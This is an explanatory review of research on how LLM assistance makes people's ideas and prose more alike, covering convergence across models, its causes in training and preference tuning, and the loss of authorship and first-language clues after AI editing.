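In at least one large experiment, seeing AI ideas made a group's own ideas more varied. More than 800 people from over 40 countries looked at example ideas and then thought of one of their own. The examples came from earlier participants, with varying numbers of ChatGPT ideas mixed in. When people saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more diverse over time, but individual ideas were no more or less creative. Seeing only a few AI ideas did not increase the group's diversity of ideas.

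The opposite results can both be right, because the comparisons differ. In the brainstorming studies, people without ChatGPT came up with ideas on their own or searched the web. In this study, everyone saw other people's ideas, which can also cause imitation, and ChatGPT may have added ideas that were new to the group. People also saw the AI's ideas as examples instead of asking it to do their task, so they had less reason to submit its ideas as their answers.

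Overall, the evidence still suggests that ideas become less varied when people ask an LLM for help with the same task. PsyPost reports that researchers who combined results from many studies also concluded that generative AI makes creative work more uniform. Combining studies makes it less likely that the effect is a fluke of one small sample. But it can't remove weaknesses that the studies share, such as similarity scores that rise with text length, or show what happens with newer models.

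### After the AI is gone

If AI-assisted ideas are alike only because people copy the AI's suggestions, the similarity should disappear when they stop using it. If people also learn the AI's way of approaching a problem, some similarity should remain. A fair test would give one group AI help, give another none, and then have everyone do a new task alone.

The combined analysis looked separately at studies that had tested people on new tasks afterwards, and found signs that the similarity carries over. The researchers told PsyPost that this evidence was preliminary. It is in some tension with Padmakumar and He's finding that writers kept using their own varied phrases alongside the model's. But people might keep their habits of phrasing and still pick up a way of generating ideas, such as always giving a toy a cheerful alliterative name.

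It also matters how similar the new task is to the old one. Someone who has just seen ChatGPT's list of gift ideas will remember it when asked for more gifts, as they would remember a magazine article. Similar answers on an unrelated task a month later would be much stronger evidence of a change in how people think.

### When fewer ideas matter

A company that runs a brainstorming session usually wants one excellent idea, so duplicates don't help. Suppose each idea has a 10% chance of being excellent. Ten people with ten different ideas then have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one excellent idea. If AI doubles each idea's chance to 20% but leaves the ten people with only three distinct ideas, the group's chance falls to 49% (1 − 0.8³).

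With five distinct ideas, though, the chance would be 67%, slightly better than without AI. A group can therefore lose variety without being worse off if the remaining ideas are good enough. The gain in quality might well outweigh the mild loss of variety in the essays and stories, but probably not the near-total overlap among the brick-and-fan toys. Higher average ratings alone don't show that a group is better off, because that depends on its best idea.

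In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, each person's list was as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards. Terwiesch warns in Penn Today that people who rely on ChatGPT alone will "soon run out of ideas, because they're too similar to each other", which may be true of someone who keeps asking for more. Similar ideas are a greater danger for organisations that collect them from many people, because they may count fifty similar proposals as fifty independent opinions.

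Overlap matters much less when people aren't pooling their ideas. If two strangers give their mothers the same birthday present because an AI suggested it, neither loses anything. But if residents all ask an AI what to say in a consultation on a new bus route, they may send in well-argued letters about traffic and emissions without anyone mentioning that the proposed stop is on the wrong side of the road for the school.

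## Why do different AI models pull writers in the same direction?

If the residents all used the same AI model for their letters about the bus route, the letters could easily make the same points. Using different models would make the letters more varied only if the models gave different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, for things like mottos and product descriptions, and called the dataset Infinity-Chat. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

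Each model usually gave similar answers when it received the same request more than once. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between those answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which averaged 0.81, both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

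Any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a length and tone, so a similarity of 0.8 looks more extreme than it is when Jiang and colleagues compare it with the 0.1 to 0.2 found between answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues looked for a fairer comparison in the original data. They found that answers to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

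Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on 12 topics. Average similarity within a model was 0.805, matching the original result. Of the 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study has a human baseline to show whether people would be more original. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that LLMs wrote most of the submissions.

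### Common patterns in the training data

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, which produces a base model. Their collections overlap because they all draw heavily on the public web. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue that predicting the next word favours common patterns and smooths over rare ones. This is only part of the explanation, because a model that has learned that people write "but" 80% of the time and "however" 20% can reproduce that mix by choosing at random with those odds. Something else has to make the model choose the most common option more often than people do.

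*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) provides the best evidence that models share favourites before any further training. The researchers had the base versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, from three different developers, complete sentences such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama compared time to a wide range of things, including a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence to imitate a chatbot. With this addition, 87% of Llama's metaphors compared time to a river, while 85% of OLMo's and 76% of Qwen's compared it to a thief. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but they had different favourites for nostalgia (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost).

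These favourites may come from chatbot output rather than human writing. The training text of recent base models probably includes a lot of chatbot output, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged so readily because its training text contained more of it. In a preliminary analysis, they also found that the frequency of a comparison in the training text did not by itself predict whether a model would favour it.

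Hamilton and Mimno (2026) provide stronger evidence that models don't simply copy common patterns in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts such as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories had a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "clockmaker". "Elias" appeared 900 times as often as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

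The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the pattern. The 11 words were rare in the web text. They were more common in the stories used in later training, but only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contained any of them. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that the later training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. They have not tested this or retrained the model without the 3,053 stories, so *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) goes too far in calling their result an end-to-end attribution.

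### When raters prefer typical text

Developers also use preference tuning, which trains a model to produce answers that human raters, or models imitating them, score highly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can make a model repetitive if raters slightly prefer familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the base model gives to an answer *y*. Suppose the reward for that answer is its true quality, *q*(*y*), plus a bonus for being likely:

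*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Tuning tries to raise the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the tuned model and the base model. The best solution to this problem has a known form, in which ∝ means "proportional to" (the probabilities still have to add up to 1):

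*p*\*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

Inserting the reward turns the bonus into exp((α/β) log *p*(*y*)), which is the same as *p*(*y*) to the power α/β. The result is:

*p*\*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*q*(*y*) / β)

Any positive bias raises the original probabilities to a power above 1. When several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels out, leaving only the original probabilities raised to that power.

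For example, suppose a base model has three equally good ways to phrase a sentence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Two writers who ask the model for help would then get the same phrasing 50% of the time, up from 38%. With a power of 5, the most likely phrasing would have a probability of 0.92.

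This makes each model more repetitive, but it makes two models more alike only if the same phrasing is the most likely in both. If a second model gave the first two phrasings the opposite probabilities, 0.3 and 0.5, squaring would slightly lower the chance that the two models produce the same phrasing, from 34% to 32%. Typicality bias can therefore explain convergence between different developers' models only if their base models already share the same tendencies, as Fortier and colleagues found for doubt and language but not for nostalgia.

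To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful when a base model gave it a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using another base model, GLM 4.5, both clearly above zero. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one about 54–62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of those datasets, so not all of these results are evidence about human taste.

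Of two equally correct answers, the clearer and better organised one may be both more likely and more helpful, so part of the estimated bias could be a reasonable preference for clarity.

The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token (a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, 0.57 on the per-token scale is about 0.003 on the whole-answer scale. If β were 0.1, the power would be about 1.03, far below the 2 in the example. Even a power that small could matter, because whole answers can differ enormously in probability. But the test supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

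Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove raters' bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include that bias.

### Where the variety disappears

If preference tuning were the main cause, models should stay varied until developers apply it. Studies disagree about whether they do. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the base model on example answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that this first stage preserved diversity and that preference tuning then reduced it. In two other studies, though, much of the variety had already gone before preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tülu 3, an open model, at each stage. Karouzos, Tan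 and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did the same for two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries and questions about values. Both studies used embeddings to measure differences in meaning:

| Share of the base model's diversity left | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 46% | 38% | 62% |
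| After preference tuning | 24% | 34% | 39% |

The choice of examples seems to matter. Olmo 3 Think learned from answers by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost the most at that stage. Olmo 3 Instruct learned from a broader mix and kept more, although the comparison is imperfect because its training started from the fine-tuned Think model. After a final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, the two versions ended up close, at 38% and 34%.

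Other LLMs wrote many of these training examples, so a developer's model could pick up the narrow range of another company's model even if the two companies share no raters. Jiang and colleagues suggest AI-written training data as one possible reason that models are similar, but they did not test this.

Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning examples create a model's favourite metaphors or only bring out existing ones. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on topics outside the test. The model then showed a clear favourite for four of the five test topics, even though none of those favourites appeared in the examples. When the researchers added a metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, the model didn't use it and still compared time to a river in 48% of cases. It picked up the sandwich comparison only when the examples included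 five to seven copies of it.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplifies choices that were already common in a model's writing and doesn't introduce new ones. Their result with repeated copies limits that conclusion, because real training uses far more examples, and many of them may resemble one another. A few thousand similar stories could be enough to teach a model about Elias and the lighthouse.

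Some of the variety lost in tuning was not worth keeping, because base models ramble and make mistakes. An LLM judge preferred stories by the tuned versions of Olmo 3 to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues studied tasks with checkable answers and found that removing wrong answers explained most of the lost variety in one programming test, but only about 17% in a test of following instructions.

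They also found that the tuned models varied their wording more but their meaning less. For stories by Olmo 3 Think, a score for variety of phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while one for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Van Nuenen's edited stories likewise had a richer vocabulary but a more uniform style.

Other comparisons from 2026 also found that tuned models are usually less varied, but by different amounts. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared base models with their own tuned versions on stories beginning "Once upon a time", and found that larger models generally lost more variety. In *The Alignment Tax*, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B gave ten answers with essentially the same meaning to 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for its base model. A tuned Mistral model did so for only 1%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*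 found that some models were more varied than the text they were supposed to imitate. Tuning therefore doesn't always narrow a model's range, and its effect depends on the model and the data.

### Similar ideas of good prose

Developers may also aim for the same kind of writing. Companies keep most of their tuning data private, so this is hard to check, but public preference data gives some support. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters tend to choose longer answers and reward flattery. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were slightly more positive and supportive. If different companies' raters share these tastes, the companies' models will independently move toward long, agreeable prose.

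Shared data could strengthen the effect. Many developers use a reward model, a program that learns from ratings to score new answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the style of whichever LLMs wrote the answers in popular public datasets. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item, and found that reward models matched human ratings less closely when people liked the answers about equally. Training with such a reward model could also push an LLM toward one of several answers that people find equally good.

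LLMs seem to have similar preferences when they judge text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites research in which Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79–84% of their preference rules, but that research covered which web pages the models favour, so it is weak evidence about prose style. The shared preferences may not come from preference tuning, because *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that later training made a model's own writing more predictable but barely changed how much it preferred predictable writing.

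Developers' similar goals may explain why their models tend to produce polished, positive prose, but models from different companies still write differently. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that em dash use ranges from none in Llama's output to frequent in DeepSeek V3's, and attributes the differences to tuning. In van Nuenen's experiment, GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences while Claude split them.

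### What "improve this" leaves open

Someone who asks an LLM to improve a letter of complaint might want it to be shorter, angrier or more polite. If they don't say which, the model falls back on habits from its training, and it will probably apply a similar standard to the next person's request. A model with varied habits would respond to vague requests in varied ways, so vagueness can't cause convergence by itself.

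This would explain why the models van Nuenen tested changed stories about as much when asked to rewrite them as when asked to improve them, but less when asked to keep the author's voice. The first two requests don't specify a standard.

More specific requests may only weaken a model's tendencies, though. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways, including by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that an LLM could classify fell from 48% to about 34%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

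### From writing to editing

Most of this evidence comes from models that write something new. In editing, the draft already supplies the topic, the people and usually an opinion, so a model is unlikely to introduce a new subject or setting. The ideas a model uses most often matter more in brainstorming and co-writing, where it can suggest what to write about, but the wordings it uses most often can affect any sentence it revises.

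The effect of typicality bias on editing is less clear. Van Nuenen found that rewrites were more predictable than the originals, as one would expect if tuning favours typical text. But in the formula, *p*(*y*) is the probability of an answer given the whole prompt, which in editing includes the draft. Base models often repeat text from their prompts, so the most likely revision may change very little. Typicality bias could then make edits lighter, unless raters compare the revision with ordinary prose without considering the draft.

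Researchers could test which stage of tuning, if any, makes edited texts more alike. They could show a base model several drafts paired with human edits, give it a new draft to edit, and compare the results with those from the same model after each stage of tuning. Running the test on several developers' models would show whether their edits resemble one another before tuning or only afterwards.

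## Do edited texts still show who wrote them?

If AI editing makes people's prose more alike, it may also remove clues to who they are. Some are obvious. In the invented story about the button shop, "gran" and "car park" suggest a British writer, and the LLM replaced both. Most clues are slight habits that show up only in averages over many people. Sourati and colleagues found, for example, that women in the US Congress used more words about social life and anxiety than men did, and that students who scored higher on extraversion used slightly more positive words (a correlation of 0.096, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

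A writer's first language (L1) leaves traces too. Japanese, Chinese and Korean have no articles such as "the". *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) found that researchers with these first languages used fewer articles in older English abstracts, while French, German and Italian researchers tended to use more subordinate clauses.

A classifier is a program that combines many weak clues into a guess. Researchers train it on texts labelled with, say, the writer's age group, and it learns how much weight to give each word or each number in an embedding. They then test it on texts that were not used in training.

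### What classifiers could still tell

Sourati and colleagues tested how many of these clues survive editing. They used speeches by 710 members of Congress, whose age, gender and party they took from records. They used questionnaires to measure the personalities of 2,348 student essayists, the moral values of 2,691 Facebook users and the empathy of 57 people who wrote reactions to news stories. They trained several types of classifier to predict these traits from original texts, then tested them on a separate set of originals and on rewrites of that set by GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro.

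They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose that older people wrote 50 of 100 texts, and that a classifier labels 40 texts "older" and is right about 30 of them. Its precision, the share of those labels that are right, is 0.75. Its recall, the share of the older writers' texts that it labels correctly, is 0.6. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here about 0.67. The same calculation for the younger writers gives 0.73, so the average is 0.70. A classifier that labelled every text "older" would be right half the time but would average only 0.33, because its F1 for the younger writers would be 0.

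Rewriting lowered F1 by an average of 0.06, or six points:

| Trait | Originals | Rewrites | Chance | Share of the lead over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

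The six-point drop matters because the classifiers were not far above chance to begin with. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows that they lost between a third and a half of their advantage over chance on most traits, and nearly all of it on age.

Individual scores varied more than the averages show. Among the moral values, the score for caring about harm to others rose from 0.619 to 0.648, while the score for fairness fell from 0.635 to 0.521, just below chance. Sourati and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and harmless may preserve or strengthen language that expresses care.

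The fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers kept only classifiers that beat chance on the originals. Some of those will have beaten it partly by luck, which may not carry over to the rewrites. The very small p-values are also weaker evidence than they look. The empathy test, for instance, used more than 6,500 comparisons between classifier runs, but only 57 people wrote the texts.

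The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), warns that AI-assisted writing could make language-based assessments less reliable in recruitment and mental healthcare. Even before anyone used an LLM, these classifiers scored about 0.66 for personality, where guessing gives about 0.51, so they would have been a poor basis for judging a job applicant.

### Older, male and Democratic

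Sourati and colleagues took texts that a classifier had labelled correctly, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and found that the classifier's mistakes on the rewrites tended to go in particular directions. It mislabelled Republicans as Democrats more often than the reverse (d = 1.35), and more often placed writers in an older age group than a younger one (d = 1.09). The shifts toward male authors (d = 0.37) and lower empathy (d = 0.35) were smaller. Other models and prompts gave similar results.

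Although empathy scores were lower for the rewrites, one of the four parts of the empathy scale, distress at other people's suffering, went up. Classifiers also rated the writers as more agreeable and more concerned about harm, so the rewrites didn't simply sound colder.

The labels for age, gender and party also depend on an unusual group of writers. A classifier trained on speeches in Congress learns how older members differ from younger ones in that setting, and staff may have drafted many of the speeches. Its errors don't show that an edited Facebook post would sound older to the writer's friends.

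### Lost clues or unfamiliar text?

A classifier trained on unedited texts can fail on edited ones even if editing preserves every difference between groups. Suppose every speech by an older politician averages 5.0 letters per word, and every speech by a younger one averages 4.6. A classifier trained on these speeches could label a speech "older" if its average is above 4.8. If an LLM's edits then add 0.4 to every average, the averages become 5.4 and 5.0, and the classifier labels every speech "older". A new classifier trained on the edited speeches could use a cutoff of 5.2 and still separate the groups perfectly.

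Sourati and colleagues trained their classifiers only on originals, so some of the six-point fall probably comes from this problem. For all six traits, the classifiers also assigned labels less evenly to GPT-3.5's rewrites than to the originals, as they would if editing pushed every text in the same direction. Training new classifiers on some of the rewrites and testing them on the rest would show how much information about the writers the editing removed.

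The researchers' analysis of individual word categories is less exposed to the problem, because adding the same amount to everyone's score leaves a correlation unchanged. They measured how strongly each category was related to a trait before and after rewriting:

| Trait and type of word | Originals | Rewrites | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral purity and religion | 0.206 | 0.211 | Yes |
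| Neuroticism and negative emotion | 0.190 | 0.199 | Yes |
| Age and the future | −0.090 | −0.037 | No |
| Loyalty and friends | 0.075 | 0.060 | No |
| Extraversion and pronouns | 0.064 | 0.055 | No |

The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell by 0.009, just enough to lose significance. Sourati and colleagues describe many such links as erased or "washed away", which is far too strong for this one. If editing weakened every link by the same small amount, those that were strong to begin with would still tend to stay significant.

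Some losses look larger. The correlation between age and words about the future fell by more than half. The gap between men and women in negative-emotion words shrank from 0.25 to 0.09 standard deviations, though the gap in social words only fell from 0.36 to 0.28. Students who scored higher on openness had used more long words, but that link was no longer significant under five of the six combinations of model and prompt, possibly because the LLMs gave everyone longer words.

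### First languages in research abstracts

Utami and Sasano looked at published writing, where authors decide for themselves whether to use an LLM. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, to sort abstracts into eight groups: American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They inferred each group from the authors' names and workplaces, so someone with a Chinese name who grew up speaking English could end up in the wrong one. The test used 1,200 abstracts on computational linguistics, with 50 from each group in each of three periods. The classifiers' F1 scores were:

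| Classifier | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.726 | 0.637 | 0.620 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.715 | 0.614 | 0.598 |

Guessing would score about 0.125, so first languages were still fairly easy to detect in the latest period. Most of the decline happened before ChatGPT. The earlier fall was statistically significant for both classifiers, and the later one for neither (p = 0.66 and p = 0.31). Utami and Sasano link the earlier fall to neural machine translation. Google introduced this in 2016, and it gave researchers much more fluent English.

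The study could have missed a substantial effect of LLMs. With 400 abstracts per period, the change in accuracy has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way, so the study can't rule out a second fall as large as the first. Many authors also may not have used an LLM. If only a fifth of authors did, and accuracy on their abstracts fell by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by only about four points.

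Other changes could have caused both declines. Research topics shifted over these years, and the training abstracts ended in 2021, so the newest test abstracts may have been harder to classify for reasons unrelated to first language.

The trend also varied between groups. With Qwen3, the score for Japanese authors fell from 0.758 to 0.462, while the score for Chinese authors barely changed (0.876 and 0.869). With Gemma, the scores for Chinese and French authors rose. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese models, which could edit English differently, but they have no data on which tools the researchers used.

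To isolate the effect of LLMs, they had Qwen3, Gemma and GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts under three prompts, ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. No model classified its own rewrites. F1 fell by 15 to 35 points across the models and periods. For the oldest abstracts, it dropped from above 0.7 to between 0.37 and 0.57.

Utami and Sasano call this an upper bound on what happens in practice, because not all authors use LLMs, and those who do may edit only a few sentences with them. It may also overstate the loss of clues, because the classifiers were trained on unedited abstracts.

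The published scores give some evidence of that problem. Precision and recall can be used to calculate how often Qwen3 gave each label to GPT-4o's rewrites. For the oldest abstracts, the share labelled American rose from about 15% to 29%, which fits the idea that LLMs push writers toward American English. But for the newest, the most common label was Korean, which rose from about 27% to 42%, even though Korean authors wrote only one abstract in eight. This is probably because the classifier had learned to associate Korean authors with some feature that also appears in LLM prose, rather than because GPT-4o made everyone write like Korean researchers.

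### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested co-writing instead of editing. The researchers asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. They gave some people in each country, chosen at random, autocomplete from GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words at a time.

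The average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts also became more alike within each country, but the increase was smaller.

Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other to see which group's writing had moved toward the other's. AI moved Indians' writing toward unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved Americans' writing toward unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12), though both effects are small. Indians also took more of their text from the AI (53% compared with 42%), so the difference between the effects may partly reflect how much each group used the suggestions. The result for Indian writers is much the same either way, but the explanation matters for judging how far the model's suggestions are to blame.

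The best evidence that AI removed clues to nationality comes from classifiers trained to tell Indian writers from American ones. Their accuracy was 90.6% on texts written without AI and 83.5% on texts written with it (p = 0.03). The researchers trained separate classifiers on the two kinds of text, so unfamiliarity with AI-assisted writing can't explain the drop. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, barely better than the 55% that a program would get by labelling every email Indian. The email task didn't ask about food, festivals or celebrities, so the AI probably affected more than the choice of examples. But only 65 people wrote with AI, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

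Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because errors fell by about the same amount for the Indian and American writers. One measurable change was in vocabulary. Without AI, distinct words made up a smaller share of the Indians' writing than of the Americans', and with AI the gap disappeared.

The texts also lost detail. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with AI, also mentioned the lamps, but most of the text was about sweets, gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth".

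There is less evidence that the AI changed people's choices. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but about the same share of Indians wrote about Christmas without AI (3 of 24) as with it (5 of 36). Three Indian texts written with AI named sushi as a favourite food and none written without it did, but three is too few to show much.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that AI sped up Americans' writing more than Indians', but their timings don't support this. Indians finished 35% faster with AI and Americans 30% faster, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.34). Americans did better only when the researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. On that measure, if two people write equally fast but one accepts twice as many suggestions, that person scores half as much. Indians did accept more suggestions, perhaps because they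 found them useful.

### Judging second-language writers more fairly

Losing traces of a first language can help writers if readers judge them negatively for those traces. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) reviews evidence that researchers from non-English-speaking countries face heavier writing burdens and a risk of biased peer review. Many of these researchers have had to pay for professional editing, which an LLM can now partly replace.

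ChatGPT seems to have improved some physicists' English. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) compared abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release. Writing quality improved significantly among authors whose first language was in the Latin or Ural-Altaic group (the latter includes Turkish), but not among speakers of Germanic languages other than English. German and Dutch are closer to English, so their speakers may have had less to gain.

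AI editing can protect people from accusations of using AI. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that seven detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI-generated. They made almost no such mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When ChatGPT made the TOEFL writers' vocabulary sound more native, the detectors made significantly fewer mistakes. Students who faced these detectors therefore had a reason to use an LLM, though newer detectors may do better.

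This evidence shows better English and fewer false accusations, but not yet fairer decisions. Testing for fairer decisions would require sending some reviewers a paper in its original English and others the edited version, then comparing their verdicts on the research. The benefit may also be incomplete. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) compared abstracts by Chinese and American researchers and found that some differences in linguistic complexity persisted after GPT-4o polished both sets.

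A second-language writer could also want fewer errors without wanting to sound American. Correcting only the grammar in the Indian participant's text about Diwali would have left in the mentions of the goddess and the lamps.

### Anonymity

AI rewriting can help hide who wrote a text, which may matter to someone reporting wrongdoing at work. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tested whether software could still identify authors after AI had rewritten their texts. Its main classifier used LUAR, the style encoder that Baumler and colleagues used. The classifier picked the right author from 50 bloggers 81.5% of the time for the original posts. After a small Qwen model rewrote the posts to sound clear and professional, accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 2% by chance. For work emails by 20 people, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 18.8%. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash had similar effects.

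Lighter edits did much less to hide who wrote a text. When the model corrected only grammar and spelling, the score of a second classifier, based on words and letter patterns, fell by just five points on the blogs. Rewriting also barely changed LUAR's score on 25 Reuters journalists, which fell from 71% to 70%, because each journalist covered a particular subject.

People are easier to identify when more of their writing is available. Malik and Awan pooled several posts by each of 20 bloggers and could identify every blogger from eight unedited posts. When the posts had been rewritten by an LLM, accuracy levelled off at around 50%. That is a big improvement in privacy, but a blogger who relied on it would still be identified about half the time. The risk could be higher if someone knew about the editing, because they could run the suspects' known writing through the same LLM and train a classifier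 on the results.

Content is harder to disguise than style. At many conferences, people who submit papers must also review other people's. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) tried to match anonymous reviews to the reviewers' own submissions. They used 298 signed journal reviews so they could check the matches, and removed the names before the test. For each review, their program ranked typically about 414 papers on related topics. It put the reviewer's own paper in the top ten 63.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% by chance. It could still match reviews to the reviewers' papers after an AI had rewritten the reviews.

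The rewriting hid much of the reviewers' style but left their expertise visible. A reviewer who asks about particular statistical packages in someone else's paper may well discuss the same packages when defending their own.

LLMs also make such clues easier to follow. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM agent internet access and had it identify users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles and comments. The agent did so with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours. Rewriting a comment in a different style would not remove the job, home town or unusual hobby it mentions.

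## Do writers and readers accept the edited text as the writer's own?

Software may fail to match an edited text to its writer even when the writer would accept it as their own. Baumler and colleagues tested this with kinds of writing in which people especially want to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows and apologies. Each of their 81 participants wrote two texts alone. For each of four others, they listed details, such as where the couple met, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words. They then edited the draft to reflect their own style.

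Editing brought the drafts somewhat closer to the participants' own styles. The average similarity between a draft and the person's unaided writing, measured with the style encoder LUAR, rose from about 0.51 to 0.56, an effect of 0.55 on Hedges' g, which is read like Cohen's d. The drafts moved more toward the writer's own style than toward other participants' styles, so people weren't just making them sound more human in general.

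But the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing, at about 0.69, than to the same person's unaided writing (g = 1.43). They also varied less from person to person than the unaided texts did (g = 1.42).

The edits suggest why. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts, but people removed only 23% of the em dashes. They also kept most uses of words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which o4-mini used often and which hardly appeared in the unaided texts.

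The writers themselves rated the edited texts just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone (g = 0.01, 95% CI −0.17 to 0.19). Asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 to write alone and 3 to use the AI draft unedited. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight than the others to the drafts' lack of originality, but not to style.

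Two features of the study's design may have made post-editing look better. Baumler and colleagues excluded people who edited none of the drafts. They also told participants that a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style, which gave them a reason to say every text sounded like them, although everyone received the bonus in the end.

### The software or the writer?

LUAR does detect writers' habits. Given one unaided text and 81 others, only one of them by the same person, it ranked that person's text first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. But its scores correlated only weakly with people's own ratings of how much a text sounded like them (r = 0.24).

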